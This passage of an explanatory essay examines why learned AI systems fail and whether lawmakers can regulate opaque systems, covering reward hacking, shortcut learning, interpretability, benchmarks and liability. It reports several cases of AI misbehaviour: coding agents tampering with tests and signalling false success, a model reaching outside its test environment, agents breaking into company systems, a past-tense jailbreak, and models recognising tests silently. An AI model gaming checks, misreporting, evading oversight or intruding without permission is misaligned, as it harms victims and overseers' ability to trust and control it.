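# Whether lawmakers understand why AI systems fail, and whether regulators can write workable rules for opaque systems

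## How learned systems fail, and what kinds of rule can be applied to them

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it will follow. A developer chooses a goal, supplies examples or feedback, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the software until it scores well on that goal. Banks use the resulting learned systems to judge borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are made the same way. Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have begun to regulate learned systems, but when one goes wrong, its developers often cannot say why, which is much less of a problem with most other products.

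### Programmed and learned software

When a bank uses ordinary software to decide on loan applications, a programmer writes out the rules. The program might refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income or who defaulted in the past three years. If it turns down an applicant, a colleague can find the line of code responsible and change it if it is wrong.

To build a learned version, the bank gathers records of perhaps 200,000 past loans, each showing what the bank knew about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The training procedure starts with a formula containing arbitrary numbers. It uses the formula to predict each borrower's chance of default, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about income or earlier defaults. Anything the system learns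 about them is stored in the final numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights.

With a very simple formula, a person can still read those numbers. Suppose the model computes

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years in current job

Then w₂ gives the effect of an extra pound of debt, and a loan officer can look it up and object to it. Most modern systems use deep learning, which does not allow this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how data pass through layers of connected units and how training sets the strength of each connection. A unit typically adds up the weighted signals from the layer before, applies a non-linear function to the total and sends the result on. Debt now enters hundreds of sums at once, and its effect on the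 result depends on the applicant's income, job and everything else in the application, so no single weight has a meaning that anyone could look up.

A learned system is opaque when even its developer cannot fully explain its outputs by inspecting it. An engineer can print every weight and repeat the calculation exactly, but lacks a shorter account, such as "too much debt for this income", that is true to the calculation and that a person could judge. Opacity is different from commercial secrecy, because a system would still be opaque if the company published all its weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, contain billions or trillions of parameters and spread each piece of information across many units. Developers design the training procedure, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what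 they learn".

### Causes of failure

A failure is behaviour that causes harm or departs from what the developer or user intended. The causes vary, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Some failures come from the training goal. Training needs a target that a computer can score, and the target is usually a stand-in for what people want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of a boat-racing game in which researchers rewarded a system for points, assuming that points would track finishing the race. The system instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players and never completed the course. This is called reward hacking, which means obtaining reward in an effective but unintended way. Coding systems now do this too. Developers train them on real software bugs and reward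 them when a hidden set of tests passes, which only approximates a correct fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists tampering with the tests and quitting early with a false signal of success among the known tricks. Human scoring does not always prevent reward hacking. In another case from *AI Finds A Way*, human judges watched a robot claw on a screen and rewarded it for grasping objects, and the claw learned to block the camera's view of an object, which looked like a grasp on the screen although the claw was holding nothing.

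A system can also pursue a sensible goal by relying on a misleading pattern in the data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so in hospital archives many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of a model that had learned to detect the condition from such an archive. The model scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A score of 1.0 means ranking every sick patient above every healthy one, and 0.5 is guesswork, so the model did best on patients whom a doctor had already treated. The size of the effect depends on the model. In the paper's own experiment, which used a newer system, the scores were much closer, at 0.840 and 0.812.

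Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Google's model for predicting flu outbreaks from search queries worked well at first, but by 2013 it was overestimating flu by a factor of two, and the company dropped it in 2015. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tentatively attributes the decline to changes in how people searched, some of them caused by Google's own product changes. Distribution shift and misleading patterns often occur together. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the example of a model that picks up on marks specific to one hospital's images. Such a model could pass every test on that hospital's scans and then fail at another hospital, because it had relied on those marks from the start.

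Other failures happen only when someone attacks or misuses the system. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. US share values fell by $136 billion and recovered three minutes later. CSET says one likely cause was that trading algorithms, forerunners of today's learned systems, rated the message as reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that a user can get past a chatbot's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

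Other faults lie outside the model. The records may be bad. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, found a skull X-ray with lung disease labels in a public archive of chest X-rays. Operators may also set a system up carelessly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, during which the model tried to reach the institute's own systems from outside. Finally, the people who are supposed to catch errors may trust a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

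These causes can look identical from the outside. Suppose the bank's model refuses too many applicants from one district. The old records may wrongly list good borrowers there as defaulters. A factory may have opened since then, and incomes may have risen. The bank may have trained the model to avoid defaults without penalizing it for turning away people who would have repaid. Or the model may be only slightly off, and loan officers who once corrected it now approve whatever it recommends. The refusal letters would be the same in every case. A law requiring cleaner records would help only with the first cause. A legislature that passed it in one of the other cases would have misdiagnosed the failure by attributing it to a cause whose removal would not prevent it.

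### What researchers can see inside a model

The obvious way to tell these causes apart is to look inside the model, which is where opacity causes the most difficulty. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They add that mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

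Interpretability research tries to change this and has made real progress. One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second, simpler network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a list of millions, many of which match concepts a person would recognise. Researchers can then trace how features affect one another, and test their explanation by suppressing a feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with finding interpretable features, identifying the internal pathways behind particular tasks and making targeted changes to behaviour.

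According to the same survey, many behaviours have no full explanation. The finer-grained methods need a lot of computation. One of them can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model of nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the survey calls extending it to the largest models intractable. Several of these tools study a simplified copy of the model, and the copy can give the same answers through a different process, so a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception in the copy has not shown that the original lacks one. Barez and colleagues add that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

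Some striking work from 2026 reads out what a model is representing at a given moment, without attempting a complete account of the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to describe in plain language the numbers that a language model produces internally while it works on a text. They train another to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, so a description scores well only if it carries the information needed to do so. When Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test although its written output did not mention one. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the team checked its findings by other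 means. A related tool, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined in October in *Circuits Updates*, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that even single units are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They used such units to detect harmful text, which worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained for the job.

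For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so reading their output reveals less.

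With these methods, a specialist with access to a model's internals can now answer some specific questions about why it did a particular thing, but cannot fully explain a large model or certify that a dangerous behaviour is absent. Outsiders can do less, because the methods require the model's internal numbers, which the firms that hold them often do not share.

### Four kinds of rule

Governments were regulating poorly understood hazards long before AI. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Car brakes can illustrate the four kinds of rule that matter most for AI.

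A prescriptive rule specifies how to design or build a product, for example by requiring disc brakes on a car's front wheels. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the product. But the rule prevents accidents only if its author was right about why cars fail to stop, and it stays in force after someone invents a better brake. *A System for Effective Rule Design*, The Regulatory Review's summary of work by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, says that such rules suit risks that are similar across firms and do not change quickly.

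Under a performance standard, the regulator sets the required result but not how to achieve it. For example, a car must stop from 100 kilometres an hour within a stated distance, but the manufacturer can use any brakes. The regulator no longer needs to know the best design, but does need a reliable measurement of the result. The National Academies warn that the necessary monitoring and testing can be costly or too unreliable to verify compliance.

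Management-based regulation requires the firm to look for the causes of failure itself. The carmaker must work out how its brakes could fail, choose precautions, document them, and repeat the exercise at intervals. Inspectors may examine the records. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied the approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and some people advocate it for AI too. It is useful where outcomes are hard to measure. Its main weakness is that inspectors must know enough to tell a sound analysis from one that is merely long.

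A disclosure rule requires the maker to provide information, such as by printing the stopping distance on the sales label or reporting brake failures to the government. The National Academies classify these rules by purpose. A label that informs buyers is close to a prescriptive rule, while a reporting duty meant to make a firm examine its own record is more like management-based regulation.

American car regulation shows how much the choice of rule depends on what the regulator can measure. For crash safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has issued hundreds of standards on features such as lighting, stability and braking, each aimed at one link in the chain that leads to deaths. For fuel economy, it sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the engineers. Because fuel consumption is easy to measure, the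 agency can regulate it without a theory of why cars burn fuel.

The bank's loan model is harder to regulate under any of the four kinds of rule. A prescriptive rule could forbid the use of postcodes, but a deep network may be able to infer the district from other entries on the form. A performance standard could cap the share of creditworthy applicants the bank refuses, but the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A management-based rule could require the bank to search for such problems and record what it found, and an examiner would then have to judge how well the bank had searched. A disclosure rule could entitle refused applicants to the main reasons for the decision, but it would work only if the bank could discover them.

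### Who does what

Legislatures seldom set technical requirements such as stopping distances. They pass statutes that impose a duty on specified parties, set penalties and usually empower an agency to fill in the detail. The duty can be very broad. One provision of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but lists no precautions.

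The regulator, normally a specialised agency such as NHTSA, turns legal duties into specific requirements and enforces them through permits, inspections and penalties. Much of the technical content comes from standards bodies, where experts, many of them from industry, agree on test methods, measurements and tolerances. Their standards are voluntary unless the law gives them some force; in the European Union, a firm that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law behind it. The firm must show that it complies, using test results, certificates, audits or incident reports. A statute may require an AI system to be accurate, but this has little effect until someone decides how accurate it must be, on which data and by what measure.

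This division of labour raises the questions of whether legislators understand why learned systems fail well enough to impose duties that address the real causes, and whether regulators and standards bodies can turn those duties into rules that someone could check against an opaque system. Either group could succeed without the other. A parliament might correctly recognise that scan-reading models rely on misleading patterns and order that they use only signs of disease, but its regulator might then find that nobody can write a test for this. Another parliament might blame careless loan officers and require a human signature on every refusal. Any inspector could check for signatures, but if the real fault lay in the bank's old records, the same applicants would still be refused.

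## The dispute over what lawmakers need to understand

Some people think lawmakers misunderstand why AI systems fail, and so pass laws that cannot prevent the failures. Others think lawmakers have never needed to understand how the things they regulate work, and that AI is no different. Surveys of legislators cannot settle either claim on their own, because each depends partly on reasoning.

### Cost without safety

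Every rule places a burden on firms and inspectors, at the least the time they spend complying and checking. A rule prevents a failure only if it changes something that contributes to it, so a legislature that has misidentified the cause imposes this burden without improving safety.

A little arithmetic shows how far this reasoning goes. Let p be the chance that the legislature has the cause right, B the value of the harm that the rule would then prevent, and C the cost of the rule, which society bears either way. The rule is worth having only if

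p × B > C

Suppose a rule costs $20 million a year and would prevent $100 million of harm a year if it targets the right cause. It is worth passing as long as the chance that it does so is above one in five. A legislature can therefore be justified in acting even when it is probably wrong about the cause. This means that people who agree that lawmakers usually get the cause wrong can, and do, disagree about what to do next.

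### "Grown, not built"

Safety advocates, who mainly worry that people will lose control of advanced AI, think lawmakers picture AI as a programmed tool. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends correcting this picture with the slogan "AI is grown, not built."

Someone who misses this will judge AI by beliefs that are true of ordinary software. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists several, including that a programmer can trace a fault to a mistake in the code and that a fault, once fixed, stays fixed. A language model's faults usually come from the combined effect of large parts of its training data, which nobody has read in full. Reading one popular dataset would take a person more than 85,000 years. Retraining may stop the bad behaviour on every prompt the developer tries, but someone may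 later find a prompt that brings it back.

Suppose a statute gave firms thirty days to repair any reported defect and certify the repair. For a payroll program, the certificate would show that the defect had been fixed. The maker of a chatbot could honestly certify only that the reported prompts no longer produced the harmful answer, and a user who reworded the request might still get it. The firm would have spent money to comply with the law without making the chatbot much safer.

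Lawmakers who find no bug behind an AI failure may look for malicious intent instead. A system can scheme, meaning that it works against its developer's intentions and hides this, without being conscious or evil, though García Martínez has met people who assume it must be one or the other. It only has to infer, correctly, that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its own goal. A law aimed only at malicious users would not cover a system that did damage while carrying out an ordinary task.

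Many policy experts reject this account. James Lewis, in CEPA's *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, argues that AI's mistakes are either coding errors or result from a lack of rules on how to write the code, and that talk of "rogue" AI misdirects policymakers. Riemer (2026), in *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity*, complains that blaming the technology excuses OpenAI's engineering. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to statutes in which an AI system "makes" a decision, because the wording hides the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and deployed the system.

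These critics are right about responsibility. A company that trains a system, connects it to the internet and sells it should answer for the results, and legislators can hold it responsible even if nobody there wrote the offending behaviour. Lewis also names some real causes of security failures, such as weak authentication and misconfigured networks. But "coding error" poorly describes most failures of learned systems. Nobody wrote an instruction telling the racing boat to circle in the lagoon. Brookings makes a similar mistake when it lists a model's weights among the things that people design, although training sets them.

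The advocates oversimplify too. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* traces almost all bad behaviour to training data and gives little weight to carelessly chosen training goals or faults outside the model. AI products also include software other than the model. One engineer, replying to a similar essay, *AI Is Not Software*, pointed out that developers of self-driving cars surround their models with ordinary programs that can take over and brake when the risk is high. People do write those programs line by line, and an inspector can read them.

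### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that lawmakers' mistake is to assume that AI products on the market do what their sellers claim. Journalists and scholars, including many critics of the industry, make the same assumption. They then debate whether a system is fair, explainable or too powerful without first asking whether it works.

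Audits of AI hiring tools are one of their examples. The auditors mostly apply the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which the selection rate for each group of applicants should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. They rarely check whether the tool's scores predict who will do the job well, so a tool that chose applicants by lottery could pass.

Raji and colleagues studied how AI products fail by narrowing a database of more than 800 controversies, compiled with help from journalists, to 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. Some systems were built to do the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke down under real conditions, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Idaho built a formula to set how much help people with developmental and intellectual disabilities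 could receive from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When recipients reported sudden cuts and asked how the formula worked, officials called it a trade secret. A court ordered its release. The builders had discarded two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, and had based the formula on the rest.

If the usual trouble with AI is that it doesn't work, much of the necessary law already exists. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," Raji and colleagues write. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a misleading claim about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive. Warranty law implies a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose.

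A database of controversies can show how products fail, but not how often. Some of the cases also have little to do with opacity. For example, outsiders could see what was wrong with Idaho's formula once the court had forced the state to disclose it, whereas nobody can do the same with the weights of a large language model.

The paper's 2022 claim that fear of losing control of an autonomous system was "extremely premature" is also dated. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee held a hearing in September 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, after some of OpenAI's had entered another company's systems without authorization. An agent that can break into a company's network is dangerous partly because it works so well, but a benefits formula built on bad records still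 doesn't work. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) urges policymakers to separate systems built to predict one thing from those built without a specific task in mind. With that distinction, lawmakers could accept Raji and colleagues' diagnosis for many of the first kind and the safety advocates' diagnosis for some of the second.

### The case for holding back

Critics of regulation cite the same ignorance to argue that Congress should do less. Adam Scott Wandt, who teaches public policy at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, argued in The Washington Times (2024) that Congress lacks, and cannot acquire, the knowledge to micromanage a technology that changes weekly. He quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz: "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area." As a warning, Wandt cites the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to ensure that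 broadcasts served the "public interest". That mandate grew into the fairness doctrine, which required balance on the air and, in Wandt's account, chilled free speech for decades.

Dickinson (2026) gives the scholarly version in *Law Proofing the Future*, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed for good detailed decisions is scattered among many people in particular circumstances. Dickinson argues that no legislature or agency can collect it all, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. Well-organized companies then steer the rules to suit themselves, and rulemaking becomes so slow and legally risky that agencies stop updating their rules, which legal scholars call ossification. Dickinson would rather rely mostly on the general law of contract, fraud and injury, which judges adapt case by case. Frazier, in *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age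 of AI*, also cites legislators' "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, as a psychological reason for caution.

If ignorance of a subject disqualifies lawmakers from regulating it, it should also have disqualified the earlier Congresses that laid the foundations of federal rules on medicine, finance and transport. Those Congresses were not made up of doctors, bankers and engineers, yet Wandt is content to let the existing rules protect the public from AI.

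Another of Wandt's examples works against the conclusion. In the 1960s a California legislator tried to ban cars with internal combustion engines because they polluted. Engines later became far cleaner without a ban. Wandt mostly credits innovation and consumer demand, but acknowledges that government emissions standards helped. The example therefore favours performance standards, such as emissions limits, over banning a design, and gives little reason not to regulate.

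Judges also have to work out why a system failed, even though they decide one case at a time. Fraud requires a knowing or intentional misrepresentation, and a company whose chatbot invents a refund policy may not have known about it. Someone hurt by a defective product can sue its maker, but Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. One difficulty they cite is that courts weigh the harm against the cost of more testing. No amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, so courts struggle to say how much would have been enough.

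The Consumer Federation of America objects to the pessimism. It argues that putting new technologies with unknown risks under the same label as systems with long records of specific harm scares policymakers into believing they are not equipped to deal with either.

A bill to license the developers of the largest AI models would suit the safety advocates, who want targeted regulation of the most advanced systems and point out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must first show that their products are safe. It would not cover the Idaho formula or most of the other cases that Raji and colleagues describe. Dickinson would expect it to protect the large companies that could afford a licence.

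They all believe that lawmakers have the cause wrong, so their disagreement must come from the other terms in the arithmetic. ControlAI, the group for which García Martínez briefs parliamentarians, speaks of human extinction, which makes B so large that even a small p can justify an expensive rule. Raji and colleagues think p is easy to raise, because a regulator can often check whether a product does what its seller claims without understanding how it works inside. Wandt and Dickinson expect p to stay low no matter how many briefings legislators attend, and C to be high and lasting. Teaching legislators how models are trained would not settle a dispute about how large the danger is or how well governments learn.

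### Legislating without knowing the mechanism

People who hold the second position accept that most legislators could not explain how a neural network learns, but think they don't need to. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, asked members of Congress about this. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, thought reading about AI was enough preparation for writing laws about it. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, replied that "you don't need to do drugs like heroin" to know they should be regulated.

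The comparison with heroin is a good answer to the colleagues who insist that anyone overseeing AI must use it regularly. Asking a chatbot for recipes teaches little about how it was made, and someone who does so every day may still believe that a programmer wrote the answers. The comparison is a much weaker answer to the argument from misdiagnosis. Heroin itself is harmful, a laboratory can identify it, and a ban takes away nothing that most people want. A language model that can help break into a network can also correct a student's code. Unless a legislature is willing to ban the whole product, it has to identify the harmful uses or features, which requires some idea of what causes the harm. Even with heroin, a ban reduces deaths only if lawmakers have correctly judged how users and dealers will respond.

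Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, points out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Part-time student, full-time congressman. Rep. Don Beyer is learning AI* that lawmakers regularly vote on complicated legal, financial, health and scientific subjects. He says the rules of Medicaid and Medicare, the programme for older Americans, are as complicated as anything in computing. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and wants his colleagues to understand it clearly, but his comparison supports the idea that a legislature can handle matters few of its members have mastered, with help from expert staff and bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office.

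Medicaid's complexity, though, suits delegation, because people wrote its rules and a specialist can usually trace a refused claim to a particular clause. Idaho's formula shows what can go wrong when a calculation replaces the clause. The state had delegated the decision, but when recipients appealed, the reviewing officials could not explain the formula's results and said they lacked the authority and expertise to question them.

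Delegation has clear advantages over guesswork by politicians, because an agency can hire engineers, investigate accidents and revise a rule without waiting for a new statute. But somebody still has to work out why the system failed. Legislators can usually assume that someone can do this for a drug or a bridge, but even the developer of a learned system may not know why it failed. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August 2026 asking the two companies to explain how their agents had escaped from test environments. The request was sensible, but it left the diagnosis with the companies under scrutiny. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that the parties best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so.

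A legislator who relies on experts must also choose among them, and some experts are wrong or have something to sell. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the safety advocates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes one case. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim at a Senate forum and later, when pressed, acknowledged that it was untrue. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Most legislators are not machine learning researchers, and they could reasonably have relied on the claim to write a law that assumed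 developers could understand how their models work.

Better advisers would help lawmakers. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the technology office it closed in 1995. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to evaluate the failures behind recent incidents with a view to regulation. Legislators would still depend on advisers under both proposals, which are meant to ensure that not all of those advisers work for AI companies.

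Delegating to an agency reduces what legislators have to understand, but they must still judge where the danger lies, because they decide whom the agency will regulate. If they cover only the largest models, they are assuming that danger grows with size, and the statute would miss Idaho's formula. A statute limited to hiring and lending would miss an agent that broke into a hospital's computers, because its drafters assumed that danger depends on use.

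### Two laws against the same harm

The second position is strongest when the law forbids or penalizes a result. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that he was planning a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. A hypothetical case shows how much less lawmakers need to understand to write such a law than to write a rule about design.

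Suppose that in one year AI agents break into other companies' computers ten times, doing $5 million of damage each time. A legislature is considering two bills. The first would require developers to test agents only on machines with no internet connection. The second would make the developer pay for the damage whenever its agent enters a system without permission.

Legislators have to know how the break-ins began to judge the first bill. If four began on test machines connected by mistake, and the other six while customers were using agents for ordinary online work, the bill could prevent at most $20 million of the $50 million in damage. Legislators who believed that all ten had started in tests would overestimate its value by a factor of two and a half. If the next year's break-ins all came from agents in ordinary use, the rule would prevent none of them, and developers would still have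 to follow it.

The second bill makes developers liable for the full $50 million, whatever the cause. One developer might discover that it had been rewarding agents for finishing a task by any means, and change the training. Another might give its agents fewer passwords. A third, unable to find the cause, could take its agent off the market or set money aside for claims. The legislature does not have to know which response is right, only that break-ins do harm, that a court can establish whose agent was responsible, and that developers can prevent break-ins better than anyone else.

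That last item is also a judgement about causes, though a much easier one. The law must say who pays if a customer ordered the break-in or the victim left its system open. Judges need more causal knowledge if the bill makes developers liable only for negligence, because they must then decide which reasonable precaution the developer failed to take and whether it would have prevented the break-in. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a bargain that requires still more, in which companies receive immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. A legislature that accepts this bargain gives up liability for the break-in itself, so it needs to be confident that auditors can find what makes agents break in.

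Writing a flat prohibition requires as little technical understanding as writing a liability rule. Liu reported that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Anyone can understand such an order, but a company that cannot predict everything its agent will do may be able to guarantee compliance only by switching the agent off.

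Liability also comes after the damage. It deters developers that expect to be around to pay, and it compensates victims when the company can afford to. The disasters that safety advocates fear most would exceed any company's means and might leave nobody to sue. To prevent them, a legislature has to specify in advance what a developer must do or prove before releasing a system.

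## The case that opaque systems cannot be held to safety standards until they can be explained

Carmakers and drug companies have to show that their products are safe before they sell them, and many politicians want AI companies to do the same. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, listed the safety regimes for aircraft, cars, drugs and medical devices and added, "AI safety is no different." Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and lawyers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, quote his remark in *Beyond Benchmarks* as a typical mistake. They argue that nobody can yet show in advance that a system built by deep learning is safe. Plenty of tests exist, but scientists know too little about how these systems work to say what passing one implies.

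### Why a crash test works

A regulator can test a product in only a few of the situations in which customers will use it, and so needs some reason to expect that the results will hold in the others. For crash tests, that reason comes from physics. The energy that a car's structure must absorb grows with the square of the speed, so a crash at 60 kilometres an hour involves 36% of the energy of one at 100. A car that protects its occupants at the higher speed should also protect them at the lower one. Engineers also know which features, such as the colour of the paint, make no difference.

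Drug trials depend more on sampling. A company gives the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, chosen at random, and compares the two groups. Doctors can apply the result to later patients who resemble those in the trial in the traits that change the drug's effect, such as age, kidney function or pregnancy. They know which traits matter from pharmacology and experience. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, which showed what can happen when regulators do not test for the right things. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then began to demand stricter trials.

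The usual test for a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain 100 dangerous requests, which a safe chatbot should refuse, and 100 harmless ones, which it should answer. If every dangerous request happens to end with a question mark and every harmless one with a full stop, a model that has learned to recognise danger and a model that refuses anything ending in a question mark will both score 200 out of 200. If the second model were an ordinary program, an inspector could read its rule and reject it, but with a deep network the inspector has only the score.

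Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Developers make shortcuts more likely when they adjust a model repeatedly until it passes a test, because with enough attempts some version will pass by luck. Stanovsky and colleagues say this happens even when the questions are secret.

Their argument has four steps:

1. A test before release justifies approval only if it predicts how the product will behave in situations that the test left out.
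2. To make that prediction, someone must know which features of a situation affect the result, either to calculate the untested cases or to choose test cases that represent them.
3. Nobody knows this for deep networks.
4. So a benchmark score cannot justify approving one.

To support the third step, Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from a benchmark called AIR-Bench and wrote each in 20 ways, keeping the meaning but changing details such as punctuation, capitalization and the wording of the instructions. They gave every version to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety scores for the best and worst versions were at least five percentage points apart, and for Mixtral 8x7B the gap reached 20. The tested models were fairly small, and the study compared versions of the requests with one another, not benchmark results with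 behavior in use. Still, an engineer listing in advance what affects a chatbot's safety would probably not have included capitalization.

They also looked for a testing method in the law. The EU's AI Act encourages benchmarks for high-risk systems without specifying any, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized evaluations" in equally general terms. They think lawmakers left the method out because none exists. The omission is weaker evidence than they suggest, because statutes usually leave measurements to regulators and standards bodies.

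Many researchers distrust benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, finds that a rapidly growing number object to how benchmarks define what is safe.

### Unexplained drugs and unexplained people

The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and psychiatrists still debate how it works. If the FDA can approve a drug without knowing its mechanism, an AI regulator could presumably do the same for a neural network.

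Stanovsky and colleagues reply that when a drug does harm, scientists correct their causal theory and regulators correct the rules, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. That may be true, but regulators first approved lithium because patients who took it did better in trials than patients who did not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes similar trials of AI, which assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and then compare the outcomes. Benchmarks involve no such comparison, so they cannot show how a system affects the people who use it. A hospital could run a trial of a triage system without anyone understanding the system's weights.

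The example of lithium shows that approval need not always wait for an explanation. It does not justify approving AI systems on benchmark results, and trial results carry over to later use less easily for AI than for drugs. Lithium stays the same, whereas a company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times a year, customers find new uses for it, and some people search for wordings that get past its safeguards. A trial can reveal a lot about a scan reader that one group of hospitals uses for one purpose, but much less about a general chatbot. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) accepts the findings of the wording experiment and proposes statistical certification as a remedy, which would also require no explanation.

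Regulators have sometimes accepted opaque systems without requiring strong trials instead. In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) note that the FDA does not require diagnostic algorithms to be interpretable for clearance, and that it has authorised many devices based on past data from a single site.

Zhang (2025) raises a different objection in *Nirvana AI Governance*, whose title comes from the economist Harold Demsetz's term "nirvana approach", the habit of condemning the real world for falling short of an ideal. Zhang argues that policymakers should instead compare AI with the people it would replace, whose brains are also black boxes. Judges and loan officers give reasons for their decisions, but these may not be the true ones. Zhang quotes the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who describe a double standard in which some policies require a level of transparency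 from machines that may be unattainable, but accept ordinary practical reasons from people.

Stanovsky and colleagues answer that the law controls people by holding them accountable, and that punishment cannot reform an AI system. But a court can punish the company, which can retrain the system. Their argument about testing suggests a better answer. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers a few streets. The examiner cannot explain how the candidate's brain works, but long experience shows that people who can drive on those streets can usually drive on others, and that drivers tend to fail for familiar reasons, such as fatigue or alcohol. A network that passed the same test might fail in ways no human driver would, and every copy of it would have the same fault.

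The double-standard objection works against a rule that requires a complete explanation of every automated decision, since no official could meet that rule either. It doesn't refute the argument about testing, which holds that people's behaviour in a test predicts their later behaviour better than an AI system's does. That can be true even if people aren't explainable.

### Using only interpretable models

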